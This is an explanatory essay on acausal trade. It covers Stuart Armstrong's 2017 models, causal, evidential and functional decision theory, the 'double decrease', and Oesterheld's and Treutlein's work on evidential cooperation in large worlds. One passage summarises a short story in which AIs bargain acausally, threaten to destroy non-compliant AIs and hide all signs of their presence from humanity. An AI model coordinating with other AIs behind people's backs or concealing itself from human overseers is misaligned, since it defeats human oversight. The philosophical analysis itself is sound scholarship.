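# Stuart Armstrong's conclusion on acausal trade: sound in theory, doubtful in practice

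## What acausal trade is, and the model Armstrong built in 2017

Acausal trade is mutually beneficial action by agents who cannot affect or contact each other and so rely on predicting each other. Each agent gives up something to do what the other would want, because it expects the other to do the same. The two might live so far apart that light from one never reaches the other, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists. The idea grew out of a puzzle in decision theory, the study of rational choice, about whether two self-interested players can cooperate when they cannot talk, make threats or build up a reputation. Stuart Armstrong (2017), then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked through the idea in *Acausal trade*, a series of short posts. He expected subtle theoretical problems but found mostly practical ones. Proponents of evidential cooperation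 in large worlds, a related proposal for cooperating with distant agents who decide in similar ways, have mostly been more hopeful.

### Cooperating with a copy

The simplest case is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players in separate rooms each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each get a thousandth of what two cooperators each get.

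In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) describe a player who can see that the opponent is a copy with identical source code. The player knows that this code will yield the same policy for both of them, but can only find out what the policy is by making the decision. Three theories of rational choice differ on whether the player should cooperate.

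Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should judge an act only by what the act causes. The copy is in another room, and nothing the player does will change its choice. So the player treats that choice as fixed and defects, because defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so both leave with $1,000.

Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should judge an act by what it should expect to be true, given that it acts that way. The player's cooperation is excellent evidence that the copy cooperates too, so the player should expect $1,000,000 if it cooperates and $1,000 if it defects. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected value if the player thinks the probability that the other's choice will match its own is above 50.05%.

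Functional decision theory is the view that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two players to working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither influences the other. A player considering defection must therefore assume that its copy would defect too. This leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection to compare, and the player cooperates because mutual cooperation is better for it.

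The evidential and functional theories agree here but differ in other cases. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary world in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading of the evidential theory, an agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes. The lesion doesn't run or predict anyone's decision procedure, so its correlation with smoking gives her no reason to abstain.

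MacDermott and colleagues express the differences as formulas. U is the agent's utility, a numerical measure of how well its goals are met, and D is its decision. The operator "do" stands for an intervention that sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes.

- The causal theorist picks the act d with the highest E[U | do(D = d), observations].
- The evidential theorist picks the act with the highest E[U | D = d, observations].
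- The functional theorist picks the decision rule r with the highest E[U | do(rule = r)].

Unlike the first formula, the third intervenes on the rule behind the act, which affects every place where that rule operates, including the copy. It also leaves out the observations, so the agent chooses the rule that would have been best before it learned anything about its situation. MacDermott and colleagues call this property updatelessness. It is irrelevant to the dilemma between copies but important for the pre-existence deals below.

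Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the case for defecting even against a psychological twin. On this view, cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign but doesn't cause the good outcome. Functional decision theory has met resistance in academic philosophy. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published his referee report on a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's article that a philosophy journal had rejected, and added that he thinks the account is wrong. Armstrong sides with functional decision theory, and his model assumes agents who do too. A reader who accepts the causal theorist's argument should expect acausal trade to fail at the first step, before any practical difficulty.

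Copies are also an easy case, since acausal trade is supposed to work between agents who differ. Some formal work suggests that such agents can still cooperate. Earlier researchers had studied a program that cooperates only with opponents whose source code is identical to its own. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses provability logic to build programs that can cooperate with opponents written differently, and that never cooperate with one that defects. But these programs read each other's code, while acausal traders must work out what the other side is like from general knowledge alone.

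In *“Fully” acausal trade*, Armstrong (2019) distinguishes a copy in the next room, whom the player will deal with after both have chosen, from a copy in the next universe, whom the player will never meet. He calls only the second case "fully" acausal, and his 2017 model is of that kind.

### The rooms

The model has N rooms. The agent in room i exists with some probability, has its own utility function uᵢ and acts only inside its room. It can accept a lower uᵢ to raise the utility of an agent in another room. The agents never interact. They may not know how many rooms there are, whether the other rooms are occupied, or what the other agents want.

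Acausal trade is only worthwhile for an agent that cares about what happens outside its own room. Suppose the agent in room 1 wants there to be statues, the agent in room 2 wants there to be music, and neither cares where. If room 1 has plenty of instruments and room 2 has plenty of marble, each agent can serve the other's goal more easily than its own, so both would gain from a swap.

Armstrong leaves out several hard questions. The universe may well be infinite, but he sees no clear way to rank outcomes across infinitely many disconnected pieces of it, so he keeps N finite, though possibly very large. He also takes the scales for comparing agents' utilities as given. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its preferences, so comparing one unit of its utility with one unit of another agent's has no fixed meaning until somebody picks a scale. And he skips the bargaining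 by defining a fair deal as one in which both sides gain equally on those scales. These omissions are large, since two agents who cannot communicate also cannot haggle, but they make the basic case easy to calculate.

Suppose two agents are both certain to exist, and each can raise the other's utility by giving up some of its own. The amount given up per unit is small at first and then grows. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by x, raising it slightly further takes x of its own utility per unit. An agent that gives x therefore loses the integral of t from 0 to x, which is x²/2. If both agents give x, each receives x and loses x²/2, for a net gain of x − x²/2.

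That gain is largest at x = 1, where one more unit of help takes as much from the giver as it adds to the recipient. Each agent then gives up 1/2, receives 1 and ends up 1/2 better off than with no trade. The net gain falls to 0.375 at x = 0.5 and to zero at x = 2, where each agent gives up 2 to receive 2.

The bargain is a prisoner's dilemma. If one agent gives 1 and the other gives nothing, the giver loses 1/2 and the other gains 1. Two causal decision theorists would therefore both keep their resources. Armstrong gets cooperation by assuming that both agents know all the facts above and use functional decision theory. Because their positions are symmetric, the same reasoning determines what each gives, so one agent can't give nothing while the other gives 1.

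Acausal trade works in theory in the sense that, if one accepts the decision theory, two agents with different goals and no contact each gain 1/2. The calculation assumes a lot of knowledge, since each agent knows for certain that the other exists, what it wants, what its costs are and how it decides.

### Deals made before anyone exists

Armstrong also considers whether agents should honour a pre-existence deal, which could change the whole analysis. This is a supposed agreement among all possible agents, made before any of them knows whether it will exist. An agent bound by it would serve some weighted sum of all possible utility functions, including those of agents who never exist.

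In a companion post on full decision algorithms in the *Acausal trade* series, Armstrong pictures the parties as "waiting souls", disembodied representatives of each utility function who negotiate before the universe begins. If they gave every utility function equal weight, an agent with almost no chance of existing would count as much as one certain to exist, but its weight would fall straight to zero if that chance reached zero. Weights that shrink along with the chance of existing avoid this jump.

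If two agents are equally likely to exist, their weights are equal, and the best rule for the pair is that each agent who comes to exist gives 1, the same as under certainty, whatever their probability of existing. The waiting souls therefore avoid what Armstrong calls the "double decrease", the compounding loss that occurs when agents who already exist give less help to an unlikely partner.

Their deal looks attractive from their position. Suppose each of two agents exists with probability 0.1, independently of the other. The first soul has a 0.1 chance of losing 1/2, an expected loss of 0.05. Its utility function gains 1 whenever the second agent exists, an expected gain of 0.1. The deal therefore gives it a net expected gain of 0.05.

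Now suppose the first agent exists. It gives up 0.5 for certain. The other agent's probability of existing is still only 0.1, so the first agent expects 0.1 back and loses 0.4 on average.

Both calculations are right. They differ because most of the soul's benefit comes from worlds where the first agent never exists and the second one serves its goals anyway. Those worlds contribute 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 to the soul's total, while the worlds where the first agent exists contribute 0.1 × −0.4 = −0.04. The deal works like insurance against not existing, and an agent that exists already knows it will never collect. Armstrong objects that such insurance always comes too late, because there is no earlier moment at which the agent could have taken it out.

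The strength of the objection depends on how likely the other agent is to exist. In this example, an existing agent breaks even when that probability is one half. Above that, it would prefer the deal to no trade, but so would an ordinary acausal trader, without any appeal to waiting souls. The pre-existence deal differs from ordinary acausal trade mainly when partners are unlikely to exist, and then it leaves the agents who do exist worse off. In the extreme case, the two agents cannot both exist. The waiting souls could still agree to serve each other's goals, but an existing agent would know that nobody was there to repay it.

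A defender of pre-existence deals can reply that this argument would also rule out accepting the same kind of loss in other cases, which functional decision theorists do. Armstrong answers by comparing two standard problems.

The first is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, since their contents are already fixed, and usually leaves with $1,000. But if she knew that such problems lay ahead, Armstrong argues, she would have a profit motive to change herself into someone who takes only the opaque box, because predictors who examined her after the change would put $1,000,000 in it. The change would be clumsy, because she would still take both boxes whenever the prediction was made before it. Functional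 decision theory removes that oddity.

The second problem comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. Before the toss, being an agent who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails.

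Commenters on Nesov's post disagreed about whether to pay. Some argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays must pay when the moment comes. One objected that the coin had already fallen, so paying could no longer improve anybody's chances. Armstrong partly agrees with both sides. He thinks an agent who considers such bets in advance should turn itself into one that pays, and that any reasonable agent will do so early, but that an agent who has never considered the matter until it hears "tails" gains nothing by paying. He makes the same point with a bet on whether 17 × 19 is 323. An agent could use its brief moment of uncertainty to commit itself to paying, but it does better just to do the multiplication.

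A pre-existence deal is like the mugging, except that the agent has no chance to prepare. An agent can prepare for Newcomb's problem, and usually for a mugging, but it cannot prepare before it exists, and once it exists it already knows how the coin in a pre-existence deal fell.

The formulas of MacDermott and colleagues help show where the disagreement lies. Trade between rooms needs only the idea that one decision procedure can settle what happens in several places. The pre-existence deal also needs an extreme form of updatelessness, since the agent must disregard even the fact that it exists. Armstrong roughly accepts the first idea and rejects the second, which is a consistent position. He allows that an ideal functional decision theorist may have some abstract reason to honour the deal. But he answers that an agent who had not agreed to it would never want to change its mind, and that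 humans are not ideal functional decision theorists and need not build agents that are. This shows that an agent outside the deal has no motive to join. It is less persuasive to an agent that has judged everything from behind the veil since its first moment, because that agent would see no mistake to correct.

Armstrong also names circumstances in which an agent could benefit from honouring the deal. If a large network of agents had committed to the universal agreement and were enforcing it, going along might be beneficial, though the enforcement would be the reason. An agent that could not tell whether it was real or a simulation run before its own creation might also gain by agreeing, since the simulation would still have something to insure against. The last exception depends on modal realism, the thesis that all possible worlds are as real as this one. If it is true, an agent's partners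 exist in the worlds where it was never born, and the agent could benefit from the deal if it cares what happens there. Armstrong counts this as ordinary acausal trade because he sees no philosophical difference between another world and a part of this one that nobody here can ever reach.

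## The closing post: why practice decides how much trade there is

Armstrong published the last post of his series on 16 May 2017, five days after the introduction. Besides the practical questions, he lists two large theoretical ones that remain. The first is how to handle infinitely many agents, which he again sets aside. The second is whether to honour a pre-existence deal. He still has doubts, and wonders how the parties could share a prior (a common set of starting probabilities) and how hard they must work to avoid dealing with logically impossible agents. But he is milder than in his earlier post on the subject, and calls the deal a possible option. Without such deals, he thinks acausal trade is fairly easy to model, and the open question is how much of it there would be.

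### The double decrease

A trade network is the set of agents who each give something up for the others' goals, expecting the same in return. Armstrong first worried about the size of this network jokingly, in a March 2015 post called *Have I just destroyed the acausal trade network?* A day earlier, Armstrong had suggested a way to keep particular agents out of acausal trade. Anyone who took the suggestion seriously would now expect fewer partners and offer less, and the remaining partners would foresee this and offer less too. One reader replied that people weren't doing much of this trade yet anyway.

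The 2017 series puts numbers on the joke. Take the two agents from the rooms model, for whom raising the other's utility by x costs x²/2, and let each put the other's probability of existing at q. An agent knows that it exists itself, so it pays x²/2 for certain, but it receives x only if somebody is in the other room. If both give x, each expects a net gain of

qx − x²/2.

This is largest at x = q, where the giver would lose as much by helping a little more as it would get back on average. Each agent then gives q, loses q²/2 by doing so and expects q × q = q² in return, for a net gain of q²/2.

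| Probability that the partner exists (q) | Each gives | Each pays | Expected return | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Cutting q to a tenth cuts the gain to a hundredth, because the partner is ten times less likely to be there and gives a tenth as much if it is. This is the double decrease. If the scarcity of partners were the only problem, the gain would fall only to a tenth, or 0.05. Philosophers disagree about what an agent should infer from its own existence about how common other agents are, but this doesn't affect the argument, which concerns only what happens as q changes. The rate of decline does depend on the shape of the returns to resources. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) reproduced the double decrease with square-root returns but found a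 slower decline with logarithmic ones.

The probability q can cover more than whether a partner exists. Armstrong applies the same reasoning to anything that makes an agent expect fewer partners and makes those partners expect fewer in turn, such as uncertainty about what the others want or the chance that they defect. If five independent conditions must all hold before a partner reciprocates, and each has an 80% chance of holding, the probabilities multiply to give a q of about 0.33. The gain is then about 0.054, or 11% of what a partner certain to reciprocate would bring.

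A smaller network doesn't always produce a double decrease, though. In a refinement below the post, Armstrong considers agents who know exactly how many of them there are. With three agents, each gives up 1/2 a unit of utility per partner to raise that partner's utility by 1. Each agent gives up 1 in total and receives 2, for a net gain of 1. With n partners, the net gain is n/2. An agent that loses half its partners therefore loses only half its gain, since the remaining agents have no reason to give each other less.

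They do have a reason if an agent gives up less utility by helping several goals at once than by helping each separately. In the extreme case, a single act would raise both partners' utilities by x, and the agent would give up only the x²/2 that it normally gives up to help one. Each of the three agents would then receive 2x, do best by setting x to 2, and have a net gain of 2. This is four times the gain from trading with one partner, so an agent that lost one of its two partners would lose three quarters of its gain.

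### Why partners may be scarce

Distant agents know nothing about any particular partner. As Armstrong describes them, they have some statistical picture of how the universe began and how often life evolves, and they may have run simulations, but an unusual agent can't tell them that it exists. Its existence may be evidence that agents like it are more common than they would otherwise seem. But only agents like it have that evidence, so it can expect much trade only with them.

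Armstrong imagines a community of humans who all want the same thing and will choose one member as "utility-dictator", the person whose decision counts. By coincidence, they pick someone whose way of making decisions is unconnected to the others'. Distant agents can't know this, so they treat humanity according to what they expect of humans in general. The dictator can therefore stop helping them without changing what they do, and it may be rational to defect from the trade entirely. A dictator with unusual goals has even more reason to defect, because hardly any distant agents are serving those goals. The community can't plan to use this loophole, since a plan would make such dictators more likely and distant agents could then expect them. But Armstrong concludes that there may be no acausal trade at all if every existing agent is unusual enough and wants something distinct enough.

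Trade can also fail when only one side is rare. Suppose A thinks B exists with probability 0.9, while B thinks A exists with probability 0.1. Under one rule Armstrong considers, each agent weights the other's utility by the other's chance of existing, so A gives 0.9 and B gives 0.1. A then loses 0.405 for an expected return of 0.09. Agents that join a network only if they gain from it would refuse these terms, which makes the double decrease worse. Both could expect to gain from a smaller swap. If A gave 0.2 and B gave 0.1, A would expect to gain 0.07 and B 0.015. But the two can't negotiate, so each would have to arrive at the same swap independently.

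Designers may also deliberately build agents that never trade acausally, which leaves fewer partners for everyone else.

The agents' goals must also be compatible. In Armstrong's ideal trade, one agent likes staples, another likes green objects, and both make green staples, so each gives up almost nothing. An agent that likes blue objects could make a similar deal with the staple-lover, but its goal conflicts directly with that of the agent that likes green. Simple goals have an advantage because strangers can guess them, and popular goals have one because more agents are willing to trade in return.

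Some agents are hard for strangers to help, even when the strangers know what they want. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants a network with as many nodes as possible, all of which know each other's names. A distant agent could build a second network, but its nodes would not know the names in the first, so the help would be worthless. He also argues that an agent that wants as much of something as possible is easy to help, because anyone anywhere can make more of it, but one that cares about the average is almost impossible to trade with, because extra copies made by strangers may do harm. Other agents fall in between. For example, one that values the number of unique, flourishing humans gains less from additional helpers once they start producing duplicates.

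Trade is harder still between agents with directly opposed goals. If one wants more green in the universe and the other wants less, they may have nothing to offer each other except restraint. Such goals also make extortion possible. Strangers can threaten an agent if they can make things worse by its standards, as they can by adding green if it hates green. An agent that only wants more staples can't be threatened this way, because the worst strangers can do is make none, but it may still get a bad deal.

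Agents with compatible goals still have to divide the gains, and they may not share the standard of fairness that the rooms model assumes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, gives an example in which two players who know each other's source code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The first player considers 12 each fair, while the second thinks the fair result is 11 for the first player and 13 for itself. If the first gives in, other players have an incentive to skew their own standards. If neither gives way, they end up with 8 each. Yudkowsky suggests that a player can safely accept less than its fair share as long as, by its own standard, the other player also gets less than a fair share. The two might then settle on 10 points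 for the first player and 11 for the second.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, Armstrong suggested giving each player the share that the other player considers fair for them. In this case the players would get 11 and 12, which is better for both. Other commenters pointed out that under this rule a player's standard of fairness affects only the other player's payoff, so a player can threaten to adopt a harsher standard without reducing its own payoff.

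Scott Garrabrant generalised Yudkowsky's idea in *Cooperative Oracles* (2017). Each player has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The players pick an outcome from the overlap of these sets, chosen so that no other outcome in the overlap would make one player better off without hurting another. In one of his examples, full cooperation would give two players 1 each, but each thinks that it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, it insists that the other's 0.8 be reduced by 0.1 for every unit of the shortfall. They end up with about 0.77 each, so they lose almost a quarter of what full cooperation would have given them.

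Armstrong says a large network might use Garrabrant's procedure, but the real one could be alien and unimaginable to us now. He expects agents with the broadest ideas of fairness to join the largest networks but profit less from each partner. An agent might also belong to several networks for different reasons, unless the double decrease or threats between networks make belonging to just one better.

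### Whether numbers can make up for it

Armstrong's one counterpoint to all these obstacles is that the number of possible agents could be so "absurdly high" that a lot of acausal trade happens anyway. He thinks the number probably has to be that high, because so much is guesswork when "all the other agents exist only in our heads". He doesn't estimate the number of agents or the odds that any of them would reciprocate, so the obstacles he lists are reasons to expect a small network but don't show that it is small.

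His model gives a rough idea of how many possible partners an agent would need. Suppose it has n of them, each existing with probability q, and what it gives up to help one doesn't depend on how much it helps the others. Its total gain is then nq²/2. At q = 0.01, each possible partner is worth 0.00005, so it takes 10,000 of them to match one certain partner. The agent contributes 0.01 to each of their 10,000 goals and gives up 0.5 in total. It expects about 100 of the partners to exist and contribute 0.01 each, for a total of 1. At q = 0.001, it would need a million possible partners.

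This calculation makes several assumptions that favour trade. It assumes that the first bit of help for each partner takes almost no resources, however many others the agent is already helping, whereas an agent with limited resources would have to give up more for the ten-thousandth favour than for the first. It also assumes that the agent can work out 10,000 goals correctly without using any resources, and that serving one goal doesn't undo its work on another. Finally, it assumes that the gifts the agent receives add up, but for an agent with diminishing returns, a hundred helpers may be worth much less than a hundred times one helper.

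The reason n is large also matters. If the universe contains more rooms, each as likely as before to hold a partner, the gain grows in proportion to their number. A longer list of agents who might exist does not help if the expected number who do exist stays the same. Suppose an agent expects 100 partners to exist, but now thinks they could be any of a million possible agents rather than any of 10,000. Then q falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the gain falls from 0.5 to 0.005.

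Compatible goals, by contrast, increase the gain from trade. If one act could serve every partner with the effort needed to serve one, the gain would be (nq)²/2, and 100 possible partners at q = 0.01 would match one certain partner. Real goals presumably lie between that extreme and the case where each partner takes separate effort, so the case for a large network depends on how efficiently agents can serve many goals together as well as on how many agents there are.

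### Scott's example

Armstrong knew of only one major detailed illustration of acausal trade, a work of fiction he calls "Scott's example". His summary matches Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), which Alexander first put online about five years earlier.

In one scenario, an AI wakes up near the centre of a galaxy, more than two billion years ago, and reasons that it is almost certainly not the first of its kind. An older AI would have an unbeatable lead and would probably destroy it. The newcomer could still build weapons terrible enough to win some concessions, so it decides to negotiate its surrender in advance by simulating the older AI in a sealed-off part of its mind. The simulated AI answers that it too would have woken up expecting to find something older, and would have started by planning its own surrender. Both therefore do well to follow the same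 policy, under which the stronger AI protects the values of the weaker. They might both adopt an average of their values, or the stronger might leave the weaker alone in its own star system. One reader objected that this suits only AIs with diminishing returns, because an AI that values every extra bit of the universe equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of all of it to a guarantee of half.

The elder also asks the younger AI to spare any civilisation that might one day build another AI, and to hide all signs of its presence from that civilisation. In the story, this is why humans have never seen any trace of aliens.

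Armstrong points out that the bargain isn't strictly acausal, because the younger AI expects to deal with older ones in the future and uses the simulation to estimate how they will react. In terms of his 2019 distinction, the elder is like the copy in the next room. He grants that the AI still taps into an acausal network, whose members agree not to interfere with one another or with AIs that don't exist yet. He regards this agreement as a weaker version of the universal pre-existence deal.

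The agreement in Alexander's story runs into a similar difficulty. Another reader objected that any AI considering the agreement already exists, so its creators must have survived long enough to build it, and its promise can't affect that. The elder AI in the story avoids this problem by threatening to destroy any AI that hasn't made the promise. The threat gives the younger AI a reason to agree, but only because the two might one day meet.

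## Evidential cooperation in large worlds as a reply, 2017 to 2023

Three months after Armstrong's closing post, Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, proposed a related idea that requires less of the agents involved. He argued that people on Earth may already have reason to help distant agents with other values, because deciding to help is evidence that agents who reason in similar ways will help too. This idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this work, it was previously called "multiverse-wide superrationality" and is not currently one of the centre's research priorities.

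### The argument

Oesterheld starts from a game devised by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who reason alike must each answer C or D without talking to one another. Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and answering D gives the player $5. D therefore pays a player $5 more than C, whatever the others do. But each player gets $38 if everyone answers C, compared with $5 if everyone answers D. Hofstadter called cooperating on these grounds superrationality.

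The players needn't be copies of one another. A player should answer C if doing so leads her to expect more than 2.5 extra cooperators, which means she considers each of the other players about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate.

The next step is to replace the 20 players with the inhabitants of a very large universe. Some of them presumably think about this problem much as we do, have different goals, and care about what happens here. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can raise her own utility by 1, or she can create a happy society that makes art and does science, which raises the utility of agents elsewhere by 100. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art faces the reverse choice in a world full of interesting things and neglected suffering. If the two decide alike, both do better by helping each other.

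Real agents are rarely that similar, but Oesterheld thinks that large numbers make up for weak correlations. If a billion agents are each one percentage point more likely to cooperate given that we do, we should expect 10 million more cooperators. Critics suspect that this is a gamble on a tiny probability. Proponents reply that if the chances are mostly independent, many agents will almost certainly cooperate. The reply fails if either all the correlations exist or, more likely, none do, in which case we influence nobody.

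All this still requires a decision theory that takes into account more than what an act causes. Treutlein mentions an argument by the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues that an agent who assigns even a small probability to evidential decision theory should often follow it, because far more is at stake if many agents' choices are correlated. Proponents are uneasy about using this argument on somebody who finds evidential decision theory absurd, but they don't think anyone should be that confident in causal decision theory.

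### Armstrong's obstacles again

Armstrong's traders each have to predict a partner they know almost nothing about, but in ECL that ignorance helps. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' cards and tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will answer D. If the player trusts the prediction, her own choice is no longer evidence about theirs, and she has no reason to answer C. People on Earth usually have such information about one another, so Oesterheld applies the argument to agents whom nobody here can observe.

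ECL also doesn't need pairs of agents who can help each other. In another of Oesterheld's games, players stand in a long line, and each can either give $5 to the next player or keep $2, so nobody can repay the player who gave to her. If the players reason alike and don't know their positions, each should give, because her giving is evidence that the player before her gave too. If they do know their positions, the first player gains nothing by giving and keeps her $2. The second foresees this and keeps hers, and so on down the line. Players still give if they commit to giving before learning their positions, or if they are updateless in the sense explained earlier.

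How far ECL avoids the need to model partners is less clear. Treutlein sees no principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade. An agent must still predict what a similar but not identical mind would do in a similar but not identical situation, while that mind tries to predict the agent in the same way. He thinks humans might manage ECL, though, whereas trade through detailed mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI.

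The agents must also guess what others want. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about this from biological and cultural evolution. Proponents add that even if we can cooperate with only a narrow set of agents, their values may be typical of a much wider set, such as all civilisations that evolved. For now, proponents recommend acts that benefit many value systems and require little sacrifice, leaving the details to better-informed successors. This approach makes guessing easier, but untargeted help is presumably worth less to each recipient than help that fits its goals.

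Finally, the agents need to settle on the same compromise. Oesterheld argues that they should all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions, with weights that favour nobody. If each agent gave its own goals extra weight, it would pass up some chances to give another agent a gain slightly larger than its own loss, and all of them would end up worse off.

Agents who share a goal may still not know what each of them should do. In one of his examples, each of 20 players may send in her name. If exactly five do, those five win a billion dollars each, and otherwise nobody wins anything. Perfectly correlated players who can't tell their positions apart can do no better than to each send in their name with probability 1/4. Exactly five then do so about 20% of the time, so each player has about a 5% chance of winning. This difficulty arises when the value of one agent's act depends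 on what others do, but not when each agent's contribution simply adds to the total.

Proponents concede that distant agents will have different options and may not agree on what counts as cooperating. They reply that the agents can correlate on a more abstract commitment to do their best for the combined values of everyone in the arrangement, and each can then work out what this requires where it lives. Proponents expect the remaining uncertainty to reduce the value of ECL without making it irrelevant, though they know of unpublished work that reaches the opposite conclusion. The abstract commitment makes it easier for agents to start cooperating, but they still have to decide how much weight to give each set of values.

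### What large numbers do

Treutlein wrote the first version of his report in 2018 and published a revised one in 2023. It turns ECL into a bargaining problem and compares the results with Armstrong's. Each of n players is a civilisation in its own causally isolated universe. A type is a class of players with the same values and circumstances. A plan assigns an action to every type, and in slightly simplified notation the expected utility of the plan for a player of type t is

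EU(t) = a(t→t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × a(t′→t).

- a(t→t) is the utility the player produces for itself.
- n − 1 is the number of other players.
- p(t′ | t) is the probability, for a player who knows that it is of type t, that any other given player is of type t′.
- a(t′→t) is the utility that a player of type t′ produces for one of type t by following the plan.
- Σ adds up these products over all types, including t itself.

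The sum includes t because players of the same type also benefit from one another's work. When they all join a compromise, each loses some of that benefit.

One of Treutlein's examples has two equally likely types of player. A cooperator produces 2 units of utility for every player, itself included. A defector produces 3 for every player of its own type and nothing for players of the other type. Suppose either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. With two players, each gets 2 + 2 = 4 if both cooperate and expects 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 if both defect, so defecting is better. With ten players, cooperating is better, because each gets 2 + 9 × 2 = 20 rather than an expected 3 + 9 × 1.5 = 16.5.

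Larger numbers help here only by making the player's own sacrifice small compared with what the others do. If the probability that another player is of the other type falls to 1/4, ten players get 20 each by cooperating and expect 23.25 by defecting. With a million other players, the figures are 2,000,002 and 2,250,003. However large n becomes, cooperating on these terms is better than defecting only if that probability is above 1/3.

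In general, when n is large, a type gains from a compromise if

the sum over other types of p(t′ | t) × (what a player of type t′ adds for t) > p(t | t) × (what a player of type t gives up).

The gains and losses from cooperating should both be multiplied by n − 1, where n is the number of agents, so the factor cancels out. A bigger universe holds more agents who might help, but also more agents with one's own values who would give something up. Armstrong noted as a counterpoint that an absurdly high number of agents could produce a lot of trade. On Treutlein's account, the total gain can be huge, but whether there is a gain at all, and how large it is compared with not trading, depends on beliefs about the other types.

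Those beliefs also cover how other agents decide. Treutlein shows that if some players don't reason in a correlated way, the effect is the same as giving their types less weight. Suppose the two types are equally common, but a player thinks that 90% of its own type and only 10% of the other type decide as it does. Then only one in ten of the players who matter for its choice is of the other type. A low level of correlation that is the same for both types would not have this effect when n is large.

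### How fast returns diminish

Treutlein then asks how quickly the gains shrink as the other type becomes less likely. In his examples, two types have equal resources and can spend them on either type's goals. Another player is of the other type with probability q and of the same type with probability p = 1 − q. The types' positions are symmetric, so each has the same expected gain.

With square-root returns, spending four times as much on a goal produces twice as much utility. If each player has one unit of resources, the best symmetric compromise is to spend a share q²/(p² + q²) of it on the other type. Each type then expects √(p² + q²) per other player, compared with p if everyone pursues their own goals. The proportional gain is

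√(p² + q²)/p − 1.

At q = 1/4, each player gives away 10% of its resources and expects 0.791 instead of 0.75, a gain of 5.4%.

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of utility. If each player has r units of resources, the best compromise is to spend a share q of them on the other type, and the gain is

[p ln(pr) + q ln(qr)]/(p ln r) − 1,

as long as qr is greater than 1. The table gives the gains from both formulas.

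| Probability that another player is of the other type (q) | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, r = 100 | Logarithmic returns, r = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9% |

From the top row to the bottom, the gain falls by a factor of about 67 with square-root returns, but only about 10 with logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources (r = 10⁹). In the square-root case, a player of the other type produces 0.71 units of utility for its partner at q = 1/2 and only 0.11 at q = 1/10. Such players are both rarer and much less useful at the lower q, which is the double decrease. In the logarithmic case, the figures are 20.0 and 18.4, so partners become rarer but remain nearly as useful.

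Treutlein connects this result with "Paretotopia", Eric Drexler's term for a future in which everyone cares far more about gaining from cooperation than about getting a larger share. If utility grows logarithmically with resources and there are a billion units of them, an agent gets about 97% as much utility from half of the resources as from all of them, so it has little reason to fight over the rest.

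The percentages in different columns are not directly comparable, because the logarithmic ones depend on setting the utility of one unit of resources to zero. The rates of decline are more informative, and they show that the double decrease follows from the square-root assumption. But Treutlein offers no evidence about which curve fits real agents, and returns may not diminish at all. An agent that values the billionth staple as much as the first would gain nothing in this model from partners that are no better than it is at making staples.

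### Which compromise, and who stays in it

Armstrong avoided the bargaining problem by assuming that the scales of utility were given and splitting the gains equally. Oesterheld considered putting utility functions on a common scale using their variance, which measures how widely an agent's utility varies across possible outcomes. Treutlein objected that this can leave a participant worse off. In his counterexample, maximising the sum of the rescaled utilities takes one player from 0 to −1 and the other from 0 to 3, so the first player would refuse to take part if they foresaw the result.

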